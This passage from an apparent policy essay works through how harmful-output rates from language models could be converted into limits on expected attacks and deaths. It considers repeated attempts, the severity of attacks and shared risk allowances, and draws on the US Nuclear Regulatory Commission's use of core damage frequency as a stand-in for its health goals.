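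Three thousand years without an attack would account for the attackers, their prompts and their skills together, but only if the model, its users and the rest of the world stayed the same. A first year without an attack would show only that the rate is below about three attacks a year, which is 3,000 times the tolerated rate. If such attacks already happened once a century without the model, about 30 would occur in 3,000 years, and the three that the model would add at the tolerated rate would be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

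### Where the conversion breaks

**Repeated requests.** The calculation treats the 10,000 requests as fixed, but people who are refused can ask again. At a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁴, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If 10,000 people each asked once, they would obtain one harmful output a year between them. If each tried up to 1,000 times, about 950 would succeed, and the service would add about 0.95 attacks a year instead of 0.001. The rate of harmful outputs per request would have to fall to about 10⁻⁷ to stay within the allowance.

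Real attempts aren't independent either, because attackers learn from refusals. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, paid testers can submit any text and take the harmful requests in any order, and they have an incentive to make the estimated risk as high as possible. Their results therefore include some of the effect of persistence, which a count of single answers leaves out.

A higher harmful-output rate can also attract more requests, because attackers choose models they know will help them. If a model has twice the permitted rate and this attracts twice as many requests, it causes four times the tolerated harm.

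In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the model and its filters every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks to keep up with a growing pool of attackers. The safety case also requires a cautious forecast of the risk a month ahead. In the invented deployment, if attackers' requests could double within a month, the limit would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁵ today.

The output limit also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set to 1 for a public service. It can be higher for a model with published weights, because anyone can copy the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. A factor of 10 would lower the output limit to 10⁻⁵. But a rate measured with the safeguards in place doesn't describe a model whose safeguards attackers have removed.

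A conversion factor of 10⁻³ may be an average over outputs that differ greatly in how useful they are for causing harm. For example, 99% of harmful outputs might be vague, with a factor of 10⁻⁵, while the other 1% are expert instructions with a factor of 0.1. Blocking all the vague outputs would then cut the rate of harmful outputs 100-fold but reduce the harm by only about 1%, while blocking just the expert instructions would cut the rate by only 1% but prevent about 99% of the harm.

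A trial can go wrong in the same way. If researchers gave 3,000 people only vague outputs, probably nobody would succeed, and the researchers would conclude that the factor is below 10⁻³. If they instead drew outputs at random, about 30 people would receive expert instructions and about three would succeed.

The example gives the whole allowance to one kind of attack. If ten kinds of harm share it equally, each can add at most 0.0001 events a year, and the output limit for each falls to 10⁻⁵. Testing them separately takes 300,000 clean answers for each, or three million in total. One jailbreak may break the safeguards against all ten, so the developer can't assume the failures are independent.

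In 1985, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a similar division, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Under the principle they supported, a single major issue or type of accident should use no more than about 10% of any safety objective. For language models, several companies may also have to share the allowance. Five services that each use the full 0.001 would together add 0.005 attacks a year.

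### Adding a severity weight

So far, the limit applies to attacks that kill 1,000 people, so 0.001 attacks a year means one expected death a year. To cover attacks of other sizes, a regulator could fix the expected deaths instead:

highest harmful-output rate = tolerated deaths a year / (N × c × deaths per attack)

A regulator could also give large disasters extra weight. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths in large accidents. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 1,000¹·², or about 4,000, deaths. The table applies both versions, with an allowance of one death a year, 10,000 requests and a conversion factor of 10⁻³.

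| Deaths per attack | Output limit, counting deaths equally | Output limit, with extra weight for large attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

The table keeps the conversion factor the same in every row, although larger attacks are probably harder to carry out. If an attack that kills 100,000 people were 100 times less likely to follow from a harmful output than one that kills 1,000, the limit that counts every death equally would be the same for both. The regulator therefore needs to estimate this likelihood for each size of attack, which makes the conversion factor harder to establish.

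### The nuclear regulator's stand-in

The NRC faced a similar problem when it tried to limit deaths from reactor accidents. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living within a mile of a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. In an industry method that the NRC has endorsed, these limits are 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

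Engineers could estimate the chance of an accident inside a reactor better than the number of deaths that would follow. In 1982 the NRC therefore proposed a guideline for an earlier event, a large-scale melting of the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The 1986 policy left this number out. One commissioner implied it in separate views attached to that policy, and the advisers proposed it again in 1987 (NRC, 1997). By 1990 the commissioners considered a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

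Two more steps connect core damage to deaths. The containment, a sealed structure around the reactor, should fail in no more than one in ten cases of core damage. This gives

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ releases a year

In 1997 the staff proposed the same figure, 10⁻⁵, for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. They based it on existing risk studies of plants, which suggested it would meet the goal for prompt deaths without being unduly strict. Dividing the goal of 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁵ gives 0.05, so the goal is met if each such release gives the average person within a mile at most a 5% chance of prompt death. That 5% corresponds to the conversion factor in the invented deployment. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, later studies found significant margins between the stand-ins and the health goals.

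A limit on large releases also failed as a stand-in. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release of any kind should happen less than once in a million years of operation, which the commissioners thought was within a factor of ten of the health goals. In 1993 the staff found that it was stricter by several orders of magnitude, whatever definition of "large" they tried, and the NRC stopped trying to define the term. The advisers had warned about this kind of error. Their tests for a stand-in included whether it was consistent with the goal above it, simpler than that goal, understandable to the public and not so strict that it amounted to a new policy.

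### Why core damage was defensible

Engineers calculate core damage frequency from the ways that equipment and operators can fail. Confirming a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year by observation would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The NRC has endorsed a published engineering standard for the calculation and refers to it in Regulatory Guide 1.174. A language model is easier to test directly, since a developer can run 30,000 trials, but researchers have no comparable agreement on how to choose the prompts or judge the answers.

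Core damage in a nuclear reactor normally precedes a large release of radioactive material, so preventing it removes most of the danger. But an attacker doesn't need a harmful output from the language model. They can use another model, find the information elsewhere or combine answers that a judge would label harmless.

The later steps also had evidence behind them. In NUREG-1150, a set of plant studies, the NRC estimated the frequency of severe accidents, their effects outside the plant and the overall risk. It published a draft in 1987, substantially changed the analysis after review and comment, and put a second version through two more peer reviews. There is no comparable body of work linking language model outputs to attacks. Uplift trials cover one part of the path from output to attack, mostly with beginners and safe tasks.

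The NRC accepted that different kinds of reactor might need different stand-ins for the health goals. For new designs without water cooling, the industry method compares the estimated risk directly with those goals. A conversion factor for one language model may likewise be wrong for the next, if the new model's harmful answers are more useful. Developers also replace language models within months, while a reactor design can stay in use for decades.

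The most important difference is that the reactor calculations leave out adversaries. The NRC's 1983 policy excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks. Misuse of a language model is always deliberate, so the precedent excludes the kind of risk a limit on harmful outputs is meant to control. It is a better guide for accidents, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong database.

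In 2000 the NRC's commissioners also kept the stand-in subordinate to the goal by refusing to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. One reason was that the agency's goals concern public health and the environment, while the operator is responsible for the safety of the reactor itself (NRC, 2000). A stand-in can cover only the harms that its goal covers. The NRC's numerical goals concern deaths, so they don't limit land contamination, and an output limit derived from deaths would likewise not limit fraud.

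The numbers also did not determine whether a plant received a licence. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, explains that they informed decisions for decades without becoming formal requirements. When the staff proposed making the health goals a requirement for new kinds of reactor, the commissioners refused and let applicants propose their own measures of risk. In its response to comments on the new rule, NRC (2026) describes the health goals as one acceptable choice and adds that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

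A developer following this example would use a harmful-output rate alongside other evidence and revise the rate as estimates of the conversion factor improved. The table shows what each limit would look like in the invented deployment.

| Quantity | Threshold in the example | Evidence needed | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | At most 10⁻¹⁶ for each of 10¹² harmful strings | A proof that covers every prompt, and a count of the harmful strings | Harmful answers have more wordings than anyone counted |
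| Harmful-output rate | At most 10⁻⁴ on attackers' requests | 30,000 clean answers and a reliable judge | Attackers find prompts that the testers did not try |
| Uplift, as a conversion factor | At most 10⁻³ per harmful output | 3,000 participants without a success | Real attackers are more skilled than the participants, or the real task is easier |
| Expected harm | At most 0.001 added attacks a year | Both results above and a limit on attackers' requests, or 3,000 years without an attack | Attackers are more numerous or persistent than the risk model assumes |
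| Severity | At most one expected death a year, with a lower output limit for deadlier attacks | Estimates of likelihood and damage for each size of attack | The worst attack is larger than any in the estimates |
| Capability threshold | Safeguards required if each unprotected answer adds more than 10⁻⁷ to the chance of an attack | Tests of skills that experts link to that figure | The tests miss a dangerous skill, or the experts' link is wrong |
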